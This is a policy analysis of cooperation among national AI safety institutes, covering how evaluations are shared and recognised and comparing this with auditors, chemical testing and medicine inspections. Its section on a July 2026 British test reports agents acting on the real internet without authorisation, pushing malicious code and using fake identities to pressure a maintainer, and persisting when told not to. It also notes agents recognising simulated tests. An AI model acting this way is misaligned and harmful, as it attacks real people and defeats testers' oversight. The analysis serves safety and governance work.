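Some members had no opportunity to reproduce any results. Adan and colleagues found no record that Canada or Kenya had run a model in any of the three exercises. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the July tests, but Singapore ran them. It is unclear whether Canada and Kenya wanted a larger role.

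The exercises show that institutes can share tasks, software and grading work, but not that their results are reproducible. Two institutes could test this fairly cheaply by running the same version of an open model on several hundred shared items, recording their results before seeing each other's, and publishing the outcome for each item. Auditors have fewer opportunities to compare results this way in a parallel audit, because each institution examines a different government.

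### What reached the guidance, and what still applies

The July 2026 guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science includes several lessons from the exercises, such as checking AI graders, recording settings and repeating trials. It also includes advice to calculate how many items an evaluation needs. The exercises probably contributed to this advice, but the American draft that the guide drew on is another likely source.

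The lessons on translation and agents had less influence. The guide contains no instructions for translating a test, although the members had translated tests for ten languages. The Network has also yet to turn its findings on tool failures and token limits into detailed common guidance.

The models' scores from 2025 are a poor guide to how current agents perform. Mistral Large and Gemma 2 are old models, and the agents in the July tests failed about nine in ten attempts at the Cybench tasks. Stronger agents could fail for different reasons and make better use of extra time. Seah and colleagues warned that the result on token limits might not hold for more capable models, and the Network's guide now refers evaluators to a British analysis that found higher success rates on cybersecurity tasks when budgets were larger. Evaluators should still find the point at which extra tokens stop helping,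 but they need to repeat the test for each generation of models.

The measured error rates of AI graders are out of date for the same reason. Newer graders may notice more, but they have to check longer and more complicated work from newer agents. In July 2025, the institutes noticed at least seven cases in English in which an agent seemed to realise that its environment was simulated. They could tell because the agent said so, but reading transcripts won't reveal agents that recognise a test without mentioning it.

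## What information can national institutes share with one another?

National AI safety institutes can share general test methods and organisational lessons with little risk. Results on a named model need more care, because the developer may object. Results on unreleased models and instructions for defeating a model's safeguards are suitable for only a few trusted partners. The two proposals discussed below cover these cases but have no clear rule for a failure in an institute's own testing. Britain had such a failure in July 2026, when AI agents under test acted against real people. Other testers had good reason to want to know about it quickly.

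### Five kinds of information

Suppose an institute tests whether a new model can break into a simulated company network. Its staff write a procedure and a set of tasks, then record the model's score. They may also discover a prompt that defeats the model's safeguards, or a fault in their own test.

| Information | What another institute gains | What a leak could do |
|---|---|---|
| Test methods | It can produce comparable results without starting from nothing | Little harm if the methods are general, but detailed elicitation methods could help people misuse a model |
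| Test items | It can repeat the same test | Developers may train models on the items, and some items contain dangerous knowledge |
| Results on a named model | It learns what the model can do and can check the finding | Competitors may learn trade secrets, and the developer may stop cooperating |
| Dangerous details | It can check whether other models have the same weakness | Criminals or hostile states could use them |
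| Weaknesses in an institute's own testing | It can correct the same fault before anything goes wrong | Outsiders could exploit a fault that nobody has fixed, and developers may lose confidence in the institute |

Even harmless test items lose their value once a model has trained on them, but an institute can detect this if it withholds some items. Suppose it publishes a random 100 of 300 ordinary mathematics questions and withholds the rest. If a later model answers 90 per cent of the public questions correctly but only 70 per cent of the withheld ones, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and the model has probably seen the public questions. The 70 per cent is then the better estimate of its ability.

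A secret test is also more likely to leak when more institutes hold it. If each of ten institutes had a 2 per cent chance (an invented figure) of leaking it in a given year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. An institute might therefore give a secret test to one partner and not to the whole Network. It could also run the test for a partner and return only the score, but the partner would then have to trust work it could not check.

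### Two proposals for deciding what to share

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) considers the British and American institutes, which had the most to share because their countries have leading AI companies. Sharing could help the Network's members agree on risks and spare companies conflicting demands. It could also build trust with members that have less direct access to information, and allow more institutes to contribute to research. But companies might withhold information from an institute that passed on their secrets, and a leak could help a rival state or a criminal.

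Thurnherr proposes asking two questions about any information that would be useful to share. Does it include sensitive company information? Could it advance AI capabilities or endanger national security if it leaked? The answers lead to three groups:

- Share by default: lessons about running an institute, standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software, and definitions of an AI incident.
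- Decide case by case: early research, detailed test methods, forecasts, and test results on models that are already in use.
- Withhold from the Network for now: results on models before their release, access to those models, company secrets such as model weights, and detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies.

An institute might still share information from the third group with a trusted ally. Timing also affects this choice, because a pre-release test result moves from the third group to the second on the day the model comes out. By then, another government can no longer use the result to prepare for the release.

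Thurnherr presents the scheme as provisional and wants later work to divide its broad categories more finely. The balance would change, for example, if Britain or the United States gained the power to compel companies to share information, because their institutes would depend less on companies' goodwill. Thurnherr also warns that too much sharing could produce a "monoculture" in which everyone relies on the same research. This matters for testing because ten institutes using the same faulty test could all miss the same danger.

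The Canadian AI Safety Institute starts from openness in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which Canada's industry ministry published in July 2026. It advises evaluators of every kind to be as transparent as possible by default. At a minimum, they should disclose:

- what the evaluation is for and which uses it covers
- what they measured and how
- the model or system they tested, with its settings
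- the limits of the results, including statistical uncertainty
- any conflicts of interest

The Canadian institute allows evaluators to withhold three things: datasets with dangerous content, findings from attacks on a model's safeguards that would help others attack it, and test items that developers might use for training. An evaluator who withholds a dataset should still explain how its makers created and checked it, perhaps with some artificial examples. The institute adds that withholding a small part of a test set may not be enough, because developers can use the published part to generate similar training material.

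How much detail an institute shares depends on the audience. The public should receive enough to understand the result, trusted governments can receive more under suitable controls, and developers may need the full details to fix a weakness. An institute that discovers a jailbreak could therefore share it with the developer and other members of the Network, but tell the public only what kind of weakness it was.

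The two proposals agree on the easy cases, such as standards and general methods, but differ on three points. One is how far to trust the Network. Thurnherr would decide case by case whether to give it detailed methods for drawing out dangerous abilities, while the Canadian institute considers the Network's members suitable recipients of jailbreak methods, provided the transfer is secure. Canada's institute has less of this information that could leak than Britain's or America's, which may partly explain why it trusts the Network more.

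Thurnherr and the Canadian advice also treat companies differently. Thurnherr considers the loss of a developer's trust one of the main drawbacks of sharing. The Canadian list of things to withhold does not include trade secrets or distinguish between results before and after release. An institute that followed only the Canadian advice could give its partners an honest and useful result and lose access to the developer's next model.

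The third difference concerns contaminated tests. The ordinary mathematics questions would pass both of Thurnherr's checks because they contain no company secrets or dangerous information. The Canadian proposal notes that publishing them could still ruin them as a test.

Institutes could combine the two proposals by attaching the Canadian minimum disclosures to every result they share and using Thurnherr's distinction between released and unreleased models to decide when to share it. Neither proposal covers an institute's own failures in much detail. Thurnherr's "institutional learnings" could include them, but the examples are about how to build an institute. The Canadian institute asks evaluators to report the limits of a result, which is different from warning others that a test has gone wrong.

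### What developers and governments allow

An institute's freedom to share also depends on how it obtained the information. It can usually share a scoring program that its own staff wrote, but it needs the developer's consent to let a foreign partner use an unreleased model. Test transcripts are harder to classify. The institute ran the test, but the transcripts may reveal how the developer's model reasons or how someone could misuse it.

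An access agreement can specify in advance who may see the material, which results the institute may publish and which foreign partners may receive them. Without such terms, the institute has to ask the developer each time, and a refusal could end a joint test that its partners have already planned.

Britain's institute and Anthropic negotiated terms of this kind after the July incident. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that a small number of researchers at both organisations could analyse the full transcripts, while a larger group could read versions without the sensitive information. The British institute was also giving the transcripts to the independent evaluation organisation METR for its own review. Institutes could ask developers to give Network members similar levels of access, although a developer may be more willing to admit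 a few named researchers than nine foreign governments.

The British institute depends on developers' goodwill, so it is in a weak position to insist on sharing what it learns with other institutes. If it shares more than a developer expects, that developer may stop giving it information.

The developer's own government can also intervene. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until American agencies had tested them, according to Politico reports summarised in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). A senior American official described this as existing policy for every new frontier model. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach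 Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days. The two companies had launched new models on 22 September, so even a short delay can mean that a model is tested after its release rather than before.

Pairs of countries have gone further than the Network as a whole. According to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, the agreement Britain and the United States signed in April 2024 covered joint tests, research and access to models. Later that year the two countries' institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Both companies already had agreements with the American institute, and a developer that deals with both governments has less to fear when they share results.

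Other agreements focus on less sensitive material. Britain and Australia agreed in May 2026 to work together on best practice and share research findings. Australia and Canada plan to exchange information on risks, methods, tools and evaluations, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. In ISED's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*, the two governments promise regular exchanges about their work on safety standards. Most of these subjects fall into Thurnherr's first two groups.

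### What auditors see of one another's evidence

Audit institutions have a longer record of working together on sensitive files. INTOSAI's guidance on cooperative audits distinguishes three forms by how closely the auditors work together and what they publish.

| Form | Who does the work | What they publish | What auditors see of foreign evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel audit | A separate team in each country | Usually separate national reports | Mainly shared questions, methods and conclusions |
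| Coordinated audit | Separate teams or one joint team | A common report as well as national ones if the teams were separate, or only national reports if the team was joint | Enough to agree on common findings, or the shared files of a joint team |
| Joint audit | One team from two or more institutions | Usually one report for all the institutions | The evidence the team gathers together, as far as national law allows |

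Suppose two countries pay for a bridge across their border. In a parallel audit, each country's audit institution would examine its own ministry's spending, and the two would compare conclusions at the end. In a coordinated audit with a common report, they would also have to reconcile their figures, so each would need to see some of the other's calculations. A joint team would read both ministries' contracts and could notice that a builder had charged both governments for the same steel. Discovering the fraud might require that kind of access, because each ministry's invoices could look correct on their own.

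The twelve-country audit of governments' preparations for AI shows how much institutions can do with limited access to one another's information. EUROSAI called it a parallel audit, although the common report brings it close to INTOSAI's definition of a coordinated audit. No ministry had to open its files to foreign auditors, but each institution had to accept many of the others' answers without checking them.

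National secrecy law is the main reason for such arrangements. National law gives auditors the right to read a ministry's files, but that right does not normally extend to colleagues abroad. Tax records, medical data and defence contracts often have their own secrecy rules, and an official who gives them to a foreign auditor without permission may commit an offence. Auditors can partly avoid the problem by removing names, combining figures or exchanging only conclusions. They can also agree in writing, before the work starts, on what each side may see and how to protect it, as they do for peer reviews.

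AI safety institutes could choose among the same three forms according to how sensitive the test is. For a dangerous biology test, each institute could use its own secret items and exchange only a description of the method and the result, as in a parallel audit. Two institutes with access to the same unreleased model could form a joint team and read the transcripts together. The British and American tests of 2024 are the closest precedent, because both institutes were working on the same model. The choice should also depend on what the institutes need to find out, since exchanging conclusions will rarely be enough to explain why their scores differ.

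### The British test of July 2026

The British institute's own security team discovered the July failure. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute had asked AI agents to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network, and had run the exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, an agent took unauthorised actions on the real internet. The institute counted 19 of these actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

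In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created false identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real harm. Staff stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert on 28 July, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped from a sealed environment. It had also switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks. It did both to measure what the models could do at their best. It had no system designed to monitor the agents as they worked. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable by the intended route.

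Other testers needed this information because the British institute's settings were, by its own account, common practice in the field. Anthropic separately reported four incidents in tests by a single outside partner. The partner had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it. An institute with a similar arrangement could have had the same problem without noticing.

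The British institute published its report on 4 August, a week after the alert. Before that, it told GitHub, which hosted the project, and worked with it to notify the users the model had interacted with. It also contacted other affected parties. Its report does not list other national institutes among those it notified. It may have told some of them privately, but any it did not tell would have had to wait for the public report, even if they were running similar tests that week.

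After its own review, OpenAI said it would bring together national AI institutes, independent evaluators and other developers "in the coming weeks" to discuss how to run high-risk tests safely, according to Country News. The British institute, UK AISI, paused its riskiest cyber tests. On 1 October, it reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designed tests. It published these details partly to help others doing similar work.

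UK AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations on 23 October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access is no longer standard in UK AISI's cyber tests. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) concludes that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

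The experiments by Järviniemi and colleagues support that conclusion. They replayed the incident in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test or that the internet connection was real. With all 16, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in every sample, although it usually acknowledged the harm when the researchers asked about it separately. When they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in three of 25 samples. They placed these messages in a summary of the model's earlier work, and an instruction in the original prompt might have had more effect. But relying only on a warning to the model would be a considerable risk for a tester.

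On 12 November, the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber intelligence agency, published *Securing AI testing environments*, which gives similar advice. The agency warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, and recommends limited permissions and a tested way to shut an experiment down. An institute that waited for this guidance would have received it 15 weeks after the British alert.

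The first warning could have been much shorter than any of these publications. An institute could have reported that agents with open internet access had acted against real people, and advised others to disconnect similar tests and check their logs. That message would have contained no attack instructions and little or no company information. Institutes could agree to send one another such a notice within a day or two and leave the analysis until later. If knowing about a fault would help an attacker, they could keep the notice among themselves until everyone had corrected the fault. The institute that made the mistake must still be willing to admit it, which would be easier under a standing rule than if it had to decide each time.

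### New promises to report incidents

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate".

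The Paris Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. A signatory could send its alert after a month and still keep its promise, and it could use the phrase "where appropriate" to refuse a test. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The agreement could help the institutes if its members added a time limit and stated that failures during testing count as incidents. Without that statement, a case like Britain's might fall outside the agreement because no harm resulted.

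After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China is outside the Network, so the channel could carry a warning that the Network has no established way to deliver.

Announcing the channel leaves open what each government must report, how soon, and to whom. It also does not commit either government to tell the other about a failure in its own secret tests, and doing so might reveal what its models can do. The two governments have more reason to exchange urgent warnings, for example that an AI agent has escaped its operators' control and is attacking systems in both countries. For this, they would need named contacts who can answer at any hour and an agreed minimum of facts to share, such as which systems the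 agent is attacking and how to block it. They could exchange those facts without sharing any models, tests or transcripts.

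## Could one country accept another country's evaluation of an AI model?

A government can already choose to rely on another country's test report on an AI model, but it has no general duty to do so and no agreed way to tell whether the report is trustworthy. Chemical regulators and medicine inspectors have solved both problems in their own fields. They accept evidence from abroad, and each country still decides for itself how to act on it. AI safety institutes could do the same, but they do not yet have a settled test protocol or a way to check one another's competence, and few laws give their tests any effect.

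### What auditors accept from one another

Audit institutions offer little precedent for mutual recognition. Each reports to its own parliament or court and remains responsible for its own opinion. ISSAI 100 lets an auditor use a foreign colleague's work after checking it, but does not require the auditor to accept it.

If German auditors found that a supplier had overcharged a defence programme that Germany shares with the Netherlands, the Dutch auditors could use the finding once they had examined its basis, but they could not tell their parliament that the German auditors had settled the matter.

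National auditors have also had little need to accept each other's audits. A national budget normally has one national auditor, so a second country rarely wants to repeat the audit. But chemicals, medicines and AI models cross borders, so several governments may want to test the same product.

### Chemical tests: accepting the data

A company that wants to sell a new pesticide on three continents must give each regulator the results of safety tests. The OECD's *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981) requires member countries to accept data from a laboratory in another member country if the laboratory followed two sets of common rules. The Test Guidelines, which now contain more than 160 methods, prescribe how to measure properties such as toxicity. The Principles of Good Laboratory Practice govern how a laboratory plans, records, archives and reports a study.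 A named director is responsible for each study, and quality assurance staff who took no part in it check that the laboratory followed the principles.

A 1989 OECD act, reproduced in *Revised Guides for Compliance Monitoring Procedures for Good Laboratory Practice* (1995), requires each country to appoint an authority that inspects laboratories and audits individual studies by comparing the raw data with the report. If a country does this and exchanges information about its procedures, the others must recognise its assurance that a laboratory followed the principles of good laboratory practice.

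Evaluators also check the governments' own inspection programmes. According to the OECD's *Good Laboratory Practice and Compliance Monitoring*, they visit each programme every ten years and made seven visits in 2022.

A regulator with good reason to doubt a study can ask the laboratory's home authority for information or a special audit, and may send its own inspectors to take part. If an audit reveals serious faults, the home authority can recommend that regulators reject the study. The duty to accept covers only the data. Each country decides which tests it requires and how to interpret the results, so one regulator can ban a pesticide that another approves based on the same study.

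The OECD system took more than a decade to build. Experts first drafted the laboratory principles in 1978. Members had to accept one another's data from 1981, but they did not all have to inspect their laboratories until 1989. A later act opened the system to non-members, and seven have joined the 38 OECD countries, according to the OECD.

OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* puts the net savings of its wider chemicals programme at about €309.5 million a year, almost all of it from tests that companies do not have to repeat. New pesticides account for about two thirds. Companies introduce 11 a year, spend an average of €21.5 million on testing each, and sell them in an average of 3.5 regions. Without common rules, the OECD assumes, regulators in the other 2.5 regions would refuse 35 per cent of the data:

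11 × €21.5 million × 2.5 × 0.35 = €206.9 million a year

Nobody can observe that refusal rate, because the common rules have existed since 1981. The OECD considers its assumption conservative, but the assumption rests on surveys of companies that benefit from the system. If the rate were 20 per cent, the saving would be €118 million, still far above the programme's annual cost of €8.4 million. The OECD also estimates that accepting foreign data spares about 22,800 animals a year in tests of new industrial chemicals.

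### Medicine factories: accepting the inspection

The European Union and the United States recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories, although they did not write a common inspection manual. Inspectors check good manufacturing practice, for example whether a factory uses suitable raw materials and investigates defects. The annex to *Decision No 1/2017 of 1 March 2017 of the Joint Committee* (2017), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, allows the two sides' procedures to differ as long as each side's inspections give the other enough information to apply its own rules.

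Because the procedures differ, the check on competence has to be thorough. The annex lists seven criteria:

- legal power to inspect
- proper handling of conflicts of interest
- the ability to assess and reduce risks
- oversight of the factories in the authority's area
- sufficient resources
- trained and qualified inspectors
- the means to protect the public from poor-quality medicines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assessed each EU country's authority separately. Each authority had to submit four inspection reports, training files for the inspectors who wrote them, a questionnaire on conflicts of interest and the report of an audit that the FDA had been able to observe. These audits were part of an existing European programme in which two countries examine a third country's inspectorate. The FDA first watched auditors from Britain and Norway examine Sweden's inspectorate, and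 had observed 13 more audits by March 2017, according to RAPS (2017), a professional society for regulatory staff. A recognised authority must undergo another audit every five to six years.

Each side must accept a recognised authority's inspection documents for factories in that authority's territory. To accept a document means "to rely on the factual findings" in it. If Irish inspectors record that mould was growing in a room where workers fill vials, the FDA should normally treat this as fact, then decide under American law whether to act against the product.

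Either side can refuse a document in specific circumstances, for example if the report is inconsistent or patients have received defective products, but it must give its reasons. It can also suspend its recognition of an authority. Each side keeps the right to inspect a factory itself after giving notice, although this should be exceptional.

The two sides first signed an agreement on these inspections in 1998 but never fully implemented it, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026). The new annex took effect in November 2017 with a first group of countries. It would have lapsed on 15 July 2019 if the FDA had received all the applications on time but not finished assessing them by then. The FDA recognised the last country, Slovakia, on 11 July. It completed its assessments for veterinary medicines only in May 2026,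 and the agreement still does not cover human vaccines or medicines made from blood plasma.

The agreement saves inspections, but it is hard to measure how many. *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* (Abdoo, 2019) reports that the FDA had put off 157 inspections in the EU by December 2019. A trade article, *MRA*, quotes the agency as saying that it cut its routine EU inspections by 25 per cent that year. The FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* for the 2025 financial year counted 368 recognised routine inspections in the EU and 24 in Britain, which has a separate agreement with the FDA. The FDA itself still inspected 227 drug and medical device sites in the EU, some of which made devices that the agreement does not cover.

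According to RAPS, however, FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* lists only 61 inspections by foreign partners in the same year, down from 198 the year before. The two FDA reports cover different ranges of products, which may explain part of the gap. Abdoo, an FDA official, wrote that a committee of the US National Academies had found a surprising lack of data on how well such agreements work.

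### What the two arrangements have in common

Both arrangements require a regulator to accept only the evidence itself, such as a toxicity result or an inspector's observation. The regulator can still disagree about what that evidence means for public health. Governments that tolerate different levels of risk can therefore join without settling those differences.

Both also involve direct checks, every few years, on the people who produce or verify the evidence. The FDA sent staff to watch the European audits because written assurances were not enough. A regulator that can ask questions and, as a last resort, inspect again can accept foreign work without trusting it blindly.

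Regulators in both fields already had the power to demand the tests or inspections, so recognition saved companies and governments from repeating compulsory work. Most tests by AI safety institutes are voluntary, so a duty to accept another country's results would spare them fewer repeat tests, and a company could avoid the arrangement by refusing to take part.

The two differ mainly in how much the participants have to work alike. Chemical laboratories must follow the same methods, whereas medicine inspectors only need comparable systems. Identical methods make individual results easier to trust. Comparable systems allow more national differences but require a much closer look at each authority, which helps explain why the FDA needed years for its assessments.

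### Is there a stable protocol for AI?

The Network's July 2026 guide is a start, but it covers only automated tests and does not define compliance, so a government could hardly promise to accept every result from an evaluator who claimed to follow it.

A protocol can be revised and still be stable enough for a regulator, as long as both sides accepted the numbered version used in a test before that test began. The OECD, for example, has amended its Test Guidelines almost every year, and in 2018 its Council let a technical committee make the changes.

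AI evaluation results would go out of date faster than chemical test results, though. A pesticide has the same molecules ten years later, but a developer can update a model within weeks, and better tools can reveal new abilities even in an unchanged model. An accepted AI result would need an expiry date, and would have to lapse earlier if the developer changed the model substantially.

The established standards bodies may be too slow for this. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, notes that the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission typically revise a standard every five years, and that their standards are mostly voluntary unless a law refers to them. Fort considers fast work on testing better suited to a smaller group, the governments that signed a declaration on AI at the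 2024 Seoul summit. Most of them belong to the Network. Fort expects this group to have strong expertise but low legitimacy, because so few countries would take part.

Fort gives safety thresholds for advanced models as an example of what this group could standardise. But members of the chemical system have accepted one another's data for 45 years without agreeing on how much risk is too much, which suggests that thresholds should be left until later.

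Manheim and colleagues, in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), propose a permanent board to keep AI auditing methods up to date. They argue that issuing more standards without such a board would be harmful, because the standards would be inconsistent and people would ignore them. A board could maintain the numbered versions that recognition needs. It would also need money and authority, which INTOSAI's members were unwilling to give an independent board of their own. Even a well-funded board could not force a government to accept a result.

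### Who would check the evaluators?

Accreditation is a formal finding that an evaluator is competent to do a particular kind of test. The Network does not accredit anyone. The kind of accreditation scheme it would need depends on who does the testing.

If the institutes test the models themselves, the medicine agreement is the closer precedent. Each institute would have to satisfy the others that it has skilled staff, handles conflicts of interest and keeps good records. Regular peer reviews that covered individual evaluations could provide much of this evidence.

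If private evaluators do the tests, the chemical system fits better. Each government would inspect the evaluators in its own country, and other governments would recognise its inspections. The institutes have the expertise for this, but checking private evaluators would be a new task for most of them.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing systems in high-risk fields such as aviation, nuclear cybersecurity and finance, and recommends using both public and private evaluators for AI. Public bodies would take a direct part in safety-critical evaluations, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private evaluators could handle company governance, security, and tests that only send a model questions and read its answers, all under public oversight. Private firms can expand more quickly, but a firm that a developer chooses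 and pays has a reason to be lenient if it wants to be rehired.

In the industries that Stein and colleagues studied, public bodies were more involved where the risks were more serious and the information more sensitive. This is an association, and they did not measure which systems worked best. They also roughly estimate that a large jurisdiction may need hundreds of public staff for AI audits. Few countries are likely to hire that many, which makes recognizing another country's evaluations attractive. But the tests that Stein and colleagues would assign to public bodies produce the records that developers and governments are least willing to show to foreigners.

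### Which laws could give a foreign evaluation effect?

The EU's AI Act, the most developed law in this area, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. The EU's AI Office can run its own evaluation if the developer's information is insufficient. The office might decide that a good report from a foreign institute makes its own evaluation unnecessary, but it has no duty to accept such a report.

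Developers that sign the EU's code of practice agree, with some exceptions, to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models. A foreign institute might meet that description. The AI Act explicitly provides for mutual recognition only for a different group of products, high-risk AI systems such as some medical software. Article 39 allows a foreign body to assess whether these systems comply if its country has an agreement with the EU and the body meets equivalent requirements.

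American law is further from recognizing other countries' evaluations. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's law as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

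Three major proposals in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law by early December 2026.

| Law or proposal | What it requires or would require | Could a foreign evaluation count? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers evaluate the most capable models | Yes, as evidence that the AI Office may weigh |
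| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Some systems need approval from an authorised body | Yes, if the EU has an agreement with the body's country |
| EU code of practice | Qualified outsiders evaluate the model, with exceptions | Probably, if the foreign evaluator qualifies |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety frameworks and incident reports | It would have no required audit to replace |
| Illinois law | Annual independent audits from 2028 | An auditor might use it as evidence, but it would not replace the audit |
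| MONITOR Act (Senate) | Government approval before release | Perhaps in support of an application |
| FRONTIER Act (House) | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Only if the new regulator chose to use it |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Probably only as an addition to their work |

The MONITOR Act would create the clearest opportunity for recognizing foreign evaluations, because a developer would need the government's approval and would want to reuse tests from abroad. It could also prevent recognition if the American regulator insisted on doing every test itself. The White House's short-lived attempt in September to delay British testing of new models suggests this is a real possibility.

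Accreditation is also in dispute. Anthropic circulated a bill in Congress under which evaluators would not need a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). A foreign government that received a report from an unlicensed American evaluator would have to judge the evaluator's competence for itself.

### One test report, two countries

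Suppose an institute in country A tests whether a new model can break into simulated company networks. The model succeeds in 120 of 400 tasks, or 30 per cent. The institute concludes that the risk is tolerable, and country B has to decide whether to rely on its report. Country B would need to see:

- the exact version of the model, which safeguards were on, and whether customers get the same version
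- the tasks and scoring rules, or a detailed description and some samples if the tasks are secret
- the prompts, tools and limits that the testers used, and how much effort they put into elicitation
- the result for each task, with the uncertainty and any failed or excluded runs
- the logs, or access to a random sample of them
- signs that the model recognised the test or found a way to cheat
- who paid for the work, what access the developer refused and which changes it requested
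- evidence that outsiders have recently checked the institute's work
- the date of the test and the changes that would make the result invalid

Country B could then do what chemical inspectors do in a study audit and compare a sample of the raw records with the report. Suppose it regrades 40 of the 400 transcripts, chosen at random. With a tenth of the original grading work, it would probably catch a widespread fault but could easily miss a rare one. If the institute had graded 40 of the 400 transcripts wrongly, country B would have about a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one error, assuming it recognises the errors it sees. If only eight were wrong, the chance would be about 57 per cent.

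The check would not show whether the institute had used the right tasks or tried hard enough. This matters most when a model fails, because even a hundred failures may only mean that the testers chose poor prompts. A genuine transcript of a successful attack proves that the model can carry it out, whoever ran the test. Country B can therefore accept evidence of a dangerous ability fairly readily, but should examine the elicitation closely before it accepts that an ability is absent.

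If country B is satisfied, it can accept that this version of the model succeeded in 30 per cent of the tasks under the stated conditions. It should still make its own judgement about the risk. Power companies in country A may repair security flaws within two days, while those in country B take six weeks. A 30 per cent success rate could then be tolerable in country A but unacceptable in country B. Country B might require the developer to limit access to the model until its power companies are better prepared, without implying that country A's institute had made a mistake.

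### Is recognition worth the risk?

The argument for recognition is strongest where experts are scarce. If five institutes run the same test on the same model, four of them could have been testing something else. The FDA expected its agreement with the EU to free inspectors to visit higher-risk factories. Countries with small institutes, or none, would also get results they could not produce themselves, though they would still need a few people who can read a test report critically.

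Critics can reply that a second test is sometimes worthwhile. Suppose each of two institutes has a 20 per cent chance of missing a dangerous ability. If their errors are independent, the chance that both miss it is 4 per cent. If one country instead accepts the other's result, the chance stays at 20 per cent. But repeating the test with the same tasks and prompts might not help much, because both institutes would probably share the same blind spot. The best use of a second team is to try a different method. Governments could accept one another's results on routine tests and still require two separate evaluations for the most serious dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

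It is harder to prevent developers from seeking out the easiest tester. A developer that wants a reassuring report has an incentive to choose an institute with little time or skill for elicitation, because a weak test makes a model look less dangerous. If every country had to accept the result, the least demanding institute could set the standard for all of them. The medicine agreement limits this problem because countries must accept an authority's inspections only of factories in its own territory, and moving a factory is expensive. An AI developer, however, can give any institute in the world access to its model in an afternoon.

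Accreditation would exclude the weakest testers, but a developer could still choose the most lenient accredited one. Governments could prevent this by agreeing on who tests each model. The developer's home country would be the obvious candidate because it often has the best access, but it may also want its own company to succeed. Rotation among accredited institutes would be fairer, if they had enough staff and the developer's government allowed access. Developers should also have to disclose every outside evaluation of the model, so that they could not submit only the most favourable one.

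Requiring countries to accept foreign evaluations would be premature until such rules exist. Two institutes that already work closely together could start with a voluntary trial on openly available models, in which each accepts the other's data for one well-defined test and checks a sample of the records. They could record how often they found errors and how many staff hours they saved, which would give them better evidence than the medicine inspectors had when they started.

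## Where does the comparison between the two kinds of institution break down?

Audit institutions and AI safety institutes differ in four ways that affect how they can cooperate with their counterparts abroad. Auditors have legal rights against the bodies they examine, while most institutes need a developer's consent. Each auditor examines its own government, but the institutes all test models from the same few companies. AI also changes faster than auditing, and governments compete over it in a way they have never competed over public accounts. Most of these differences make cooperation harder for the institutes, but because they test the same models, they have more to gain from it than auditors do.

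### Independence in law and in practice

Most audit institutions have legal protection. In IDI's 2023 survey, 92 per cent had legal rules for appointing their head, and 80 per cent had rules protecting the head's tenure and immunity. In practice, however, only 46 per cent reported full access to information, whereas OECD/IDI give 70 per cent for 2017. The executive had interfered in the budget process of 44 per cent, for example by cutting the proposed budget or paying late, and 14 per cent were not free to publish their reports.

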